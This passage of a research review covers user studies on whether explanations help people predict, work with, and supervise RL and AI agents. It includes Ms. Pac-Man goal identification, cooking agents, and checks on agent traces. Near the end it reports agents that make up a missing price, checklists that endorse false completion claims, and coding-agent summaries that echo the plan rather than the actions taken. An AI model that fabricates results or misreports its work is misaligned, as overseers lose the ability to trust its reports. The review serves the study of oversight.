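People may predict an agent correctly because its choice is obvious. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked 124 people with no background in AI to predict an agent in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, they saw the map, predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, and then saw what it did. A control group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw either saliency maps, or bars showing how much each kind of reward contributed to the value of each action, or both.

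On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so the explanations had little room to improve accuracy. On two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than random guessing. On three more, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. Some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen, while people in the control group used simpler reasoning, such as expecting the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

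Anderson and colleagues conclude that averaging over such different situations cancels out the effects of the explanations. Accuracy didn't improve over the session in any group. However, participants also described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and these descriptions showed differences that measuring prediction alone would have missed. People who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group. Eight participants noticed that the agent gave too much weight to future penalties for attacking its own side, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

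The choice of test situations affects how well people can score by guessing. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) needed situations for an agent that hunts a dragon on a small grid. They first used an existing algorithm that picks out the most important moments of play, but the right action in most of those moments was to shoot the dragon. Someone who always answered "shoot" would have scored well, so Gajcin and Dusparic changed the algorithm to select a wider range of situations.

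For this reason, Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that receives no explanation. If nearly everyone in that group predicts that a cooking agent holding an onion next to an empty pot will put the onion in, researchers can't use that situation to test whether an explanation helps. They learn more by choosing moments when people without the explanation disagree. The result then describes the explanation's value when the agent is hard to predict, which will be higher than its average value over a whole game.

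### When the explanation contains the answer

Asking which subtask the agent is on is the worst way to test an explanation that names the subtask, because participants who read "I am putting an onion in the pot" only have to repeat it. Gyevnar and Towers similarly note that a test of the next action can't use explanations that mention that action. They see an advantage in asking about subgoals, because an explanation can then mention the next action or the final goal without giving away the answer, but this doesn't help when the explanation names the subtask.

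Suppose the agent completes the subtask it announces 80% of the time, and people who don't see the announcement correctly predict the completed subtask 60% of the time. People who see the announcement and simply repeat it will be right 80% of the time, a gain of 20 percentage points. If the agent completed only 60% of the subtasks it announced, the gain would disappear, even though people would be reading the announcements in the same way. The test therefore measures how reliable the announcements are, which a researcher could calculate from a log without recruiting participants.

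The 20 points are still a real benefit, because an operator told the subtask knows more than one who has to guess. But they don't show that the operator understands the agent well enough to predict anything it hasn't announced.

A milder form of the problem arises when the explanation nearly contains the answer. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents with different priorities to drive on a simulated highway and to play Ms. Pac-Man. They asked 127 people about the highway agents and 159 about the Ms. Pac-Man agents. For each pair of rewards, such as those for driving fast and for changing lanes, participants judged which one the agent valued more or whether it was indifferent. Some participants saw reward bars beside still images of the game, and others saw short videos without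 bars. The moments shown were either random or ones in which the agent's choice made a large difference to its expected reward.

Reward bars improved people's judgements in both environments, while selecting the important moments helped overall only in Ms. Pac-Man. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have been "too suited for our experimental task". A tall bar for changing lanes almost directly shows that the agent values changing lanes. The bars worked less well when an agent's priorities were nearly equal. One Ms. Pac-Man agent valued eating ghosts slightly more than eating ordinary pills, and only 31% of the people who saw bars for important moments recognised this, about the rate expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Although their judgements were better, people who saw the bars were no more confident or satisfied than people who saw videos of the important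 moments.

### Testing people after the explanation is gone

One remedy is to show people explanations during a learning phase, then test them on new situations without explanations. Gajcin and Dusparic did this with their dragon-hunting agent, which could chop down trees and walls to clear its line of fire. Participants first saw ten situations, each with the agent's action and two altered situations, one in which the agent would have chopped and one in which it would have shot. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without any explanation.

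After attention checks, 121 people remained. Those who learned from altered situations generated by RACCER predicted correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for those who learned from situations generated by an older method. The difference was statistically significant, but no group saw only the agent's actions, so we can't tell whether either method improved people's predictions.

Each participant did this for two agents, one that walked around walls to save effort and one that chopped through them to save time. At the end, participants chose which agent would keep costs down and which would finish quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.2% of the time and the other group 58.6%, where chance would give 50%. People had learned to predict many individual actions without learning the main difference between the two agents, which an operator would need to know to choose between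 them.

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) did include people who only watched. Its 81 participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. They didn't know which coloured objects on the map were dangerous. The researchers chose the dangerous ones only after each person's first prediction, so that everyone started out wrong and had something to learn. All participants then saw the correct answer, and three of the four groups also received an explanation. The explanation under test compared the two routes in words, for instance by stating that going down would take the agent near the dangerous blue obstacles and that going up felt safer. The same objects stayed dangerous in the next two rounds.

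Of the people who received this explanation, 85.7% predicted both later rounds correctly, compared with 55% of those who had only seen what the agent did and 25% expected from guessing. Comparing the explanation only with guessing would have put its benefit at 61 percentage points instead of 31, because it would have included what people learned from watching the agent.

A map of the agent's value estimates and a numerical comparison of the two routes did less well than the verbal explanation, at 63.2% and 66.7%, but with about 20 people per group, the differences were not statistically significant. A researcher would need about 290 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy.

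Another design compares each person's predictions before and after they see explanations, as in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), where 29 participants predicted an agent's next move. This controls for differences between people, but participants may also improve because of practice or extra time to think. A group that answers twice without explanations would show how much of the gain comes from practice and extra time.

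The verbal explanation in the experiment by Alabdulkarim and colleagues helped on later rounds because it described which objects the agent avoids, and this remained true. A message such as "I am putting an onion in the pot" describes only the current action. After a few dozen such messages, a partner may still work out that the agent always fills one pot before starting another, and a test with the messages withdrawn would show whether the partner had learned this. A poor score on that test is no reason to turn the messages off, because the test doesn't measure how much live messages help, and a real operator would still have them.

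### Asking about what the message leaves out

If the message stays on the screen, the researcher has to ask participants to predict something that isn't in it. None of the experiments described here used an agent that reported its own subtasks, but the cooking agent could be used for one. The researcher would pause the game while the agent is carrying an onion and the display shows "I am putting an onion in the pot". Participants would trace the route they expect the agent to take and name the subtask they expect it to start afterwards. They would also predict whether the agent will wait, go around or switch to another subtask if its partner blocks the shortest way to the pot.

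To find the correct answers, the researcher saves the state of the game and runs the agent from it many times. For the last question, the researcher puts the partner in the way before each run. If the agent goes around in 60 of 100 runs and waits in the other 40, neither answer is fully right, so participants could estimate how likely each outcome is. A second group answers the same questions after watching the same stretch of play without messages. If both groups predict the route equally well, people learned nothing about the route from the message that they couldn't already see.

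*A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment close to this design. Its 60 participants knew that a simulated agent had to pick up a key, go through a door and reach a goal, but not where the key and the door were. Each image they saw showed only a small patch of the grid in front of the agent. In three different environments, each participant received three kinds of explanation: the whole path, a selection of subgoals, and moments picked at random from the path.

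The agent was flat, so the researchers had to calculate its subgoals afterwards. For each point on the path, a program simulated the agent taking some random steps and then heading for the goal again, and counted how often the agent had to return to that point. A high count means there are few ways around the point. The method picked out getting the key, passing through the door and reaching the goal.

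Participants rated the subgoals above the random moments for predicting the route, for brevity and overall, and found them more succinct than the whole path. The subgoals scored 3.38 out of 5 on whether participants felt they could predict the route. Sakai and colleagues recommend showing the whole path to people who want to know the entire process. Overall ratings correlated with how well participants felt they could predict the route (0.74) but barely with brevity (0.08). Brevity raised the overall rating only among people who felt able to predict the route.

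These figures measure how well people thought they could predict the route, since nobody had to trace it. The study could easily have asked them to draw it on a blank grid. But people who saw the whole path could have copied it, so the informative comparison would have been between people shown subgoals and people shown random moments.

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well people could predict an agent's behavior from a stated goal or a stated reward function. Fifteen people considered three tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They read either a list of facts the agent had to make true or a table of the points it would earn, then chose which of three videos matched. They were right 93.3% of the time with goals and 91.1% with rewards, a difference of one answer out of 45.

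Workload and time didn't differ significantly either, but 87% of participants found it easier to predict from goals. Both scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have detected an advantage for goals, and Rani and colleagues warn that the tasks may have been too simple. In addition, the correct video always showed the best possible behaviour for the stated objective. Trained agents often fall short of this, so an operator could reason perfectly from an agent's goal and still mispredict its behaviour.

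In another part of the study, 15 other people watched a robot or car and wrote down a goal that would produce the same behaviour. Only 17.8% of their goals were correct, compared with 46.7% of the reward functions they wrote. They often included facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it had put down by the end. In a small follow-up where the videos highlighted facts that stopped being true, 73.3% of the goals were correct. People seem to naturally describe behaviour as a series of steps. This is encouraging for subtask explanations, but it also suggests that operators could mistake a temporary subtask for part of the agent's final goal.

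### Identifying the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, carried out the test of overall goals that Gyevnar and Towers had proposed. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. The first agent earned rewards for eating dots. The second earned rewards for eating energy pills, which briefly turn the ghosts blue and edible, and for eating the blue ghosts. The third earned rewards for staying alive, and the fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its goal was to die quickly.

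The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each saw moments from the game with an explanation and chose one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training
- a text and chart of the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps
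- a sentence describing its next action
- a saliency map for that action

In the table, the column on confident answers combines "confident" and "very confident". The ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Rated understanding | Rated ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
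| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

Participants did better than random guessing on all four goals only with the video. With it, they identified the agent that hunted ghosts 69.3% of the time but the agent that ate dots only 40.5% of the time, often confusing it with the ghost hunter. The most successful participant got nine of the 16 questions right.

The result for expected rewards depends heavily on one goal. When the agent was trying to die, people identified its goal 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals. This was probably because only that agent expected negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign alone.

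People can also seem to recognise an agent's goal because they favour that answer. With the sentence about the next action, they recognised the agent that was trying to survive 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, when it was correct in only 100. Their accuracy on the other goals averaged about 23%, slightly worse than guessing. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive than trying to die. The saliency maps misled people, since the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

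People were far too confident. They rated 54% of their answers "confident" or "very confident", but only 38% of those were right. With the video, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the sentence about the next action, however, only 21% of the 48 "very confident" answers were right. People who spent longer on the survey were only slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.325).

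The ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. Participants said they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, although they were 24 points less accurate with the sentence. They probably did understand it, but knowing that the agent will go left reveals little about why. Expected rewards led to the second-highest accuracy but received the lowest ratings for both understanding and ease.

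Towers and colleagues mention several weaknesses of their study. They asked only four questions per explanation and included no attention checks in the main survey, and some participants found the instructions confusing. The agents also occasionally acted against their own goals, which would mislead people whichever explanation they saw. No group answered without an explanation, though the sentence about the next action comes close to giving none. Gyevnar and Towers had suggested using such a sentence as a baseline.

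The most successful explanation was a recording of the agent playing, which is a good reason to compare subtask messages with a few seconds of video as well as with no explanation. A live message has the advantage that it can describe what the agent is about to do, while the video shows what it did in a similar situation.

### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers let a language model make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model with explanations and another without them, and uses the difference in their accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. It justifies this with an earlier finding that such scores correlate with human evaluations of usefulness. That finding is weak support for applying the method to a new set of explanations,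 and weaker still if the human evaluations were ratings, because ratings were a poor guide to accuracy in the Ms. Pac-Man study.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models largely ignored the explanations when predicting how a classifier would label texts such as film reviews and short biographies. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a model that always gave the true label would score 50%. The language models scored above 70% on several sets of texts when given only a description of the task and the names of the labels, with no explanations or examples. To score that high, they must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes themselves.

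Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly for three of the four language models, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern. The content of the explanations seemed to matter little. One method described the label "dentist" with words about scholarship and professors, and another with words about teeth and dental qualifications. Both led to an average score of 71.2% on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

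One fix is to replace the labels with neutral names such as "Class 1", so that the language model has to rely on the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this brings back the problem of giving away the answer. They wrote an explanation that revealed only which real label each neutral name stood for, and it beat every genuine method they tested. They recommend including such an explanation in every test of this kind as a warning sign, and using more cases in which the classifier makes mistakes.

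These language models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so they were far weaker than today's best models. A stronger model might make better use of explanations, but it might also be better at solving the task without them. In the kitchen, a model that knows the recipe could predict most of a competent agent's subtasks from the scene, so the most informative moments would be when the agent does something a good cook would not.

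Poché and colleagues compared language models with one another rather than with people. Direct evidence of how models compare with people requires giving both the same test, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), where human users and language-model judges both predict a model's behaviour in two phases to test whether its explanations help. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) takes a broader approach, adapting published experiments on people for language models and checking whether the models reproduce the human results.

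The Ms. Pac-Man study would suit this approach, because Towers and colleagues published their agents, explanations and anonymised answers. A good stand-in would rank the four explanations as people did, make the same mistakes with the saliency maps, and be similarly overconfident. A model that identified every goal correctly would be a poor stand-in, because it would not reproduce the mistakes the researcher needs to find. Until a model passes this check, it is safer to use it to screen questions before people see them. For example, if it can predict the cooking agent's next subtask without the message, many people probably can too.

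## Experiments in which people work with or supervise the agent

An operator who can predict an agent may still gain little from its explanations. For example, a player who reads every message from the cooking agent might know what it will do but serve fewer soups because reading takes time. Researchers test whether explanations help in practice by having people play alongside an agent, act on its advice or check its work, and comparing those who receive explanations with those who don't.

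### What to measure

In a cooperative game, the simplest outcome to measure is the joint score, the points that the player and the agent earn together. But a strong agent may earn most of those points by itself, which leaves little room for explanations to raise the score.

Researchers can count how many errors people catch when supervising an agent, and they usually plant the errors themselves so that they know the total. The count is misleading by itself, because someone who rejects everything the agent does will catch every error. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes the goal as appropriate reliance, which means following an AI system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

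The percentage of correct decisions doesn't show how often people accept good advice or how often they reject bad advice. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 85 are good. An operator who accepts all of them makes 85 correct decisions. Another operator who accepts 75 of the good ones and rejects 10 of the 15 bad ones also makes 85 correct decisions, but only this second operator caught any of the agent's errors. Researchers should therefore report the two rates separately.

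The usual measure of workload is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. Some researchers average the answers into one number, called the Raw TLX. Low workload is not always good, since an operator who has stopped checking the agent also has less to do.

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is going on around them. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, divide it into three levels: perceiving the current state of the world, comprehending the agent's decisions, and projecting what it will do next. In the standard test, SAGAT, the task pauses at a random moment, the screen goes blank and the participant answers factual questions. In the kitchen, the questions might be how many onions are in the pot, what the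 agent considers when it picks a subtask, and what it will do next. The last question is a forward prediction test given during the task. Because interruptions can make people perform worse, Paleja and colleagues measured awareness and performance in separate experiments. As a result, nobody can check whether the people who knew more also worked faster.

### Bad advice in a restaurant game

Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, tested whether subtask explanations help people recognise bad advice. Their participants ran a restaurant kitchen in a game inspired by Overcooked, with a set time for delivering each meal. At each step, a planning program recommended the next action in one of three forms:

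- the action alone, such as "Chop the tomato"
- the action with its subtask, which in this game was the meal it served, such as "Chop the tomato for the salad meal"
- a *causal-link* explanation, which lists everything the action helps with, such as the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger

Each form came in two versions, one in which the advice was always good and one in which it was good about 85% of the time. That made six groups, and a seventh group received no advice. After the researchers excluded people who made no effort to play, 105 participants remained, 15 in each group. They played a tutorial, a practice game, two games with advice and a final game without it. They knew that the advice might be bad, and the researchers had asked them to look out for bad advice.

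The three groups that received unreliable advice followed the good recommendations at similarly high rates. People who saw the subtask avoided more of the bad recommendations in both games, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, where they avoided more than both of the other groups. In that game, the explanations helped people avoid bad advice without making them distrust good advice.

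Das and colleagues measured performance by how late the meals were. When the advice was always good, people with subtask explanations delivered meals significantly less late than people with no advice, in both games. They also did significantly better than people who received causal-link explanations. The comparison with people who had no advice combines the benefit of the explanation with the benefit of the advice.

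In the final game, when nobody had any help, the two groups that had earlier seen subtask explanations had the lowest average lateness. Both did significantly better than people who had earlier received unreliable recommendations with no explanation. The paper reports no significant difference from people who had never had any advice, so we can't tell whether the explanations taught people more than ordinary practice did. The analysis may also have left some people out, because a comparison of 105 people in seven groups should have 98 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports 67.

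The kind of mistake in the advice probably favoured subtask explanations. The program created bad recommendations by replacing the action needed now with one needed for a later meal. The explanation would then have named the later meal, which participants could compare with the delivery times on their screens. If the advice had instead been a wrong action for the right meal, the meal's name would not have helped them spot the mistake.

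The study also did not test whether the explanations were faithful. The researchers had defined the subtasks in advance as part of the planning problem, and the program looked up which meal each recommended action served, so the explanations accurately described what each action was for. The 85% refers to the quality of the advice, not the accuracy of the explanations. With a learned agent, the stated subtask might not be the one that produced the action, and an operator who relied on it could reject good advice.

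### Messages from a learned policy

The restaurant game measured lateness by adding up a fixed amount of time for each action, so stopping to read apparently didn't make people any later. People playing a real-time game with an agent do lose time when they stop to read. Fernandes and Sardinha tested messages from HA2, the two-level cooking agent, while people played Overcooked with it.

HA2's manager picks a subtask about 400 times in an 80-second game, and reporting every choice overwhelmed players in the pilot tests. Fernandes and Sardinha added a filter that allowed a message only after one of four events, such as the player blocking the agent's path or the manager switching subtasks. They ranked the events by priority and wrote a message template for each. For example, if the player was in the way, the agent announced that it was moving around them to do its subtask.

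With at least six seconds between messages, a player could receive at most 14 per game. This solved the problem of overload but delayed some updates. If the manager switched subtasks two seconds after a message, the player would not be told for at least another four seconds.

In the experiment, 38 participants, most of them experienced gamers, each played four games in the same kitchen. Fourteen received no messages, 14 saw text for four seconds at a time, and 10 heard the same sentences spoken aloud. Players without messages averaged 125.0 points and players with messages averaged 114.2. The difference, equal to about half a soup, was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Text and audio led to similar scores, and workload didn't differ significantly between the groups.

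The published averages imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the messages that runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. The messages may have done no harm, but a large benefit is unlikely for players like these.

Players who heard the messages improved by 11.2 points per game, players who read them by 8.0, and players without messages by 5.4. These differences weren't significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent faster. But they report that the groups reached about the same peak, so the groups that improved faster must have started lower, perhaps because the messages distracted people in the first game or two.

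The messages might have failed to help for at least two other reasons. Several people in the text group reported that they didn't notice the messages until later games, so they played part of the experiment without using them. The manager also sometimes changed its subtask partway through, and then the agent's actions no longer matched what it had announced. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, though it could be counted from the game logs. If most messages went out of date within a few seconds, the remedy would be a manager that changes subtasks less often, but if most stayed true, experienced players may not need the messages.

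### How many people an experiment needs

Fernandes and Sardinha had planned for 30 participants because they expected a large effect. The difference they found was 0.51 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, an experiment needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people in each of two groups. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For $d = 0.51$,

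$$n = \frac{15.7}{0.26} \approx 60,$$

or about 120 people in total. With 14 people in one group and 24 in the other, the chance of detecting a difference of that size was only about one in three. The gap between text and audio was 0.14 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 800 people per group to detect it.

It makes more sense to base the sample size on the smallest improvement worth having than on the result of a small study, which is itself uncertain. Scores in this experiment had a standard deviation of about 21 points. If the smallest worthwhile improvement is one extra soup, or 20 points, about 18 people per group are enough. If it is half a soup, or 10 points, each group needs about 60 or 70.

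Having everyone play both with and without messages also reduces the number of participants needed, because it removes differences between strong and weak players from the comparison. If people's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.7, an experiment with about 20 people in total can detect a difference of 0.51 standard deviations. But after the messages stop, people who played with them first will still remember what they learned.

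With 15 people per group, Das and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about one standard deviation. The lack of a significant difference in one of their two games is therefore weak evidence against a benefit there. The significant result in the other game probably overstates the benefit, because only a large observed difference can be significant in such a small study.

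### Novices and experts

Paleja and colleagues found that the same explanation can help one group of people and hinder another. In their Minecraft experiment, a person and a robot worked together on a house made of 89 objects. The robot gathered materials and crafted some items, while the person could also gather materials and did all the building. The robot's policy had two levels. One guessed what the person was doing, and the other used that guess to choose the robot's next action, which differs from a hierarchy where a manager directs a worker. The researchers designed both levels by hand as small decision trees.

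In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each of three displays, pausing every two minutes for a SAGAT test. One display had no explanation, another showed a short status phrase for the policy's current output, which is close to a subtask explanation, and the third showed the whole decision tree with the active branch highlighted. All three included the view from the robot's eyes, and people perceived the current situation equally well with each. Both explanations improved comprehension of the robot's decisions, but only the tree significantly improved people's ability to predict what the robot would do. Some comprehension questions were about which features the policy considered, and the tree had displayed these directly.

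In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot, once with each kind of display. Each had first built it alone, and the researchers used those times to divide them into 17 experts and 13 novices. Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the tree, even though the tree had led to the best awareness in the first experiment. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display covered both levels of the policy than when it covered only the robot's choice of action. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so they spent time reading the explanations but learned little from them.

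This fits with the slightly lower scores of the experienced gamers who received messages from HA2, although neither result is strong. Paleja and colleagues divided their participants into experts and novices only after seeing two clusters in the building times, and the novice group was very small, with 13 people. Even the novices had played at least 20 hours of Minecraft. A good next step would be to repeat the HA2 experiment with people who rarely play games, and to decide who counts as a novice before collecting any data.

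### Finding out why an agent failed

Operators may have more use for an explanation when the agent fails than when it is working well. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to work out why an agent had failed to make coffee, or had made it inefficiently. The agent acted in a small game world with odd recipes, such as coffee made with lava, so that participants couldn't guess the answer from common sense. In each of four videos, someone had removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants chose the object and what had happened to it from separate lists of four, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

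All 70 participants saw the video and four snapshots from it. Beside each snapshot, 37 of them also saw a picture of what the agent had expected the world to look like. These pictures came from a *reverse world model*, a network trained on the agent's recorded experience with the order of events reversed, so it predicts the situation before an action from the situation after it. Given the action the agent should have taken, the model generates a picture of a situation that could have led to that action.

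| What had changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| An essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| An essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| An essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

People who saw the pictures did better without spending more effort. They reported a lower workload on the Raw TLX and took about as long per video as the others (3.55 minutes, compared with 3.68).

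The conditions favoured this kind of explanation. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a world that never changed, so that a single change would make it fail. Participants could then look for the difference between two pictures. In an ordinary kitchen, the scene would differ from the agent's expectations in dozens of harmless ways, and the picture would not show which difference mattered. The experiment also didn't test whether the pictures were faithful. A researcher could test this by building the pictured world, putting the agent in it and seeing whether it takes the expected action.

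A subtask message such as "I am fetching the milk" narrows the search by identifying the step that failed, but it doesn't give the reason. Many robots already have a structure that could supply such messages, called a *behaviour tree*. *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics* (2025) describes how a signal travels down from the root of the tree and each node returns "success", "failure" or "running". Some nodes carry out skills or check conditions, and others decide in which order to run them. When a robot stops, an operator can see which node failed, but the failure may still have several possible causes. For example, a failed grasp could mean that the cup was out of reach or that the camera couldn't detect it.

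Several experiments have tested explanations of robot failures, though with robots that follow plans other than behaviour trees. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) simulated 30 failures, one for every combination of object and cause. Participants diagnosed some of them without help, then 12 new ones either with or without a hand-written explanation. Das and colleagues report that explanations with context from the robot's surroundings significantly improved people's understanding. This suggests that an explanation from a behaviour tree should include what the robot found at the failed node as well as the node's name.

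Two other designs would suit behaviour trees. In *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (2021), participants chose the cause of a failure and its remedy, and the researchers scored the two separately. This is useful because an operator may know that the robot can't reach the cup without knowing what to do about it. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) tested whether narration helps people find when a robot failed and explain why, and one of the alternatives was the raw video alone. A list of subtasks with their start times might be especially helpful for finding the failure, because the operator could skip most of a long recording.

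### Approving a plan before the agent starts

Some assistants based on language models write a plan that the user can change before the assistant acts. In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people used such an assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card and booking flights. The researchers had calculated in advance that they needed 244 participants. Each plan was a hierarchy of up to three levels, and the assistant turned each top-level step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

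Three of the six original plans had flaws. Among the people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to lead to a correct outcome, and 81% to 97% trusted each sound one. The measure of calibrated trust gave one point for trusting a sound plan or distrusting a flawed one. Someone who trusted all six plans would average 0.50, which was also the average across all participants.

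But the measure treats a flawed plan as one that will fail, which isn't always true. The plan for the credit card was flawed, yet the assistant completed the task correctly 78% of the time without help. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and without help it succeeded only 6% of the time. A user who trusted the first plan and distrusted the second would usually have been right about the outcome but scored zero on both. For an operator deciding whether to let the agent proceed, the outcome matters more than the quality of the plan.

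Editing the plans had mixed effects. In a currency task, the original plan put two transactions into one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them and always failed. When people could edit the plan, 10–13% of attempts succeeded. On a simple alarm task with a perfect plan, editing lowered the success rate from 89–95% to 75–82%. Checking each action helped in the Japan trip task, where the success rate rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. Averaged over all six tasks, the success rate was between 47% and 56% in every group, with no significant differences. Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

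The assistant used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so these success rates are out of date, but people probably still tend to trust a plan because it looks sensible. We can't tell from the experiment how useful the plans were as explanations, because no group worked without a plan.

### Checking work the agent has finished

Other operators check the work afterwards, using a *trace*, the agent's record of its reasoning and actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of this with a web-browsing agent, Magentic-UI, each with 12 people from a large technology company. In one task in the first study, participants used the agent to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find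 the youth price and made one up, and only three of the participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the trace: a flowchart of the main steps in order, much like a list of subtasks; a written answer with links to the evidence; and a checklist of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the links and 65% with the checklist. The study used different tasks for each summary, which may explain some of the gap. People also spent the most time with the checklist.

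When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often justified this by writing that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Subtask explanations are prone to the same problem, because a series of subtasks like "Find the official site, look up the prices, multiply by four visits" is sensible even if the agent invented one of the prices. Some participants found the checklist confusing because it separated the answer from the steps that led to it.

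In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary trace with a new design that linked a checklist to the full trace. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the new design and 73% with the old one, which is too small a difference to mean much with 12 participants. They found errors somewhat faster with the new design, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the old one. The checklist put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent described as complete in the trace, even if the agent was mistaken, which made its false claims more convincing.

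Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people catch errors when nothing draws attention to them. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks to do with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it contained a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

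People's stated confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation has helped them supervise. Time spent on the task was more informative, as people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs of careful checking.

An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, but the difference remained significant after adjusting for difficulty. If the effect is real, task order could easily distort a comparison between explanations, so each kind of explanation should appear equally often after a visible failure.

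People in all these experiments knew that checking was part of the job, but in everyday work they may barely read the explanation. In a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, a shortcut that can let silent defects through. Operators who watch an agent live also have to divide their attention. According to *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised agents on a split screen had to follow the written plan and the agent's actions at the same time. They concentrated on interpreting the agent and were more likely to miss manipulative designs on the websites it was using.

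Many developers rely on the agent's final summary instead. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents and found that the summary referred to only about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave most things out, so this isn't a fault in itself. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan rather than what the agent had done. Developers who read only the summary would therefore be least likely to notice large changes of plan.

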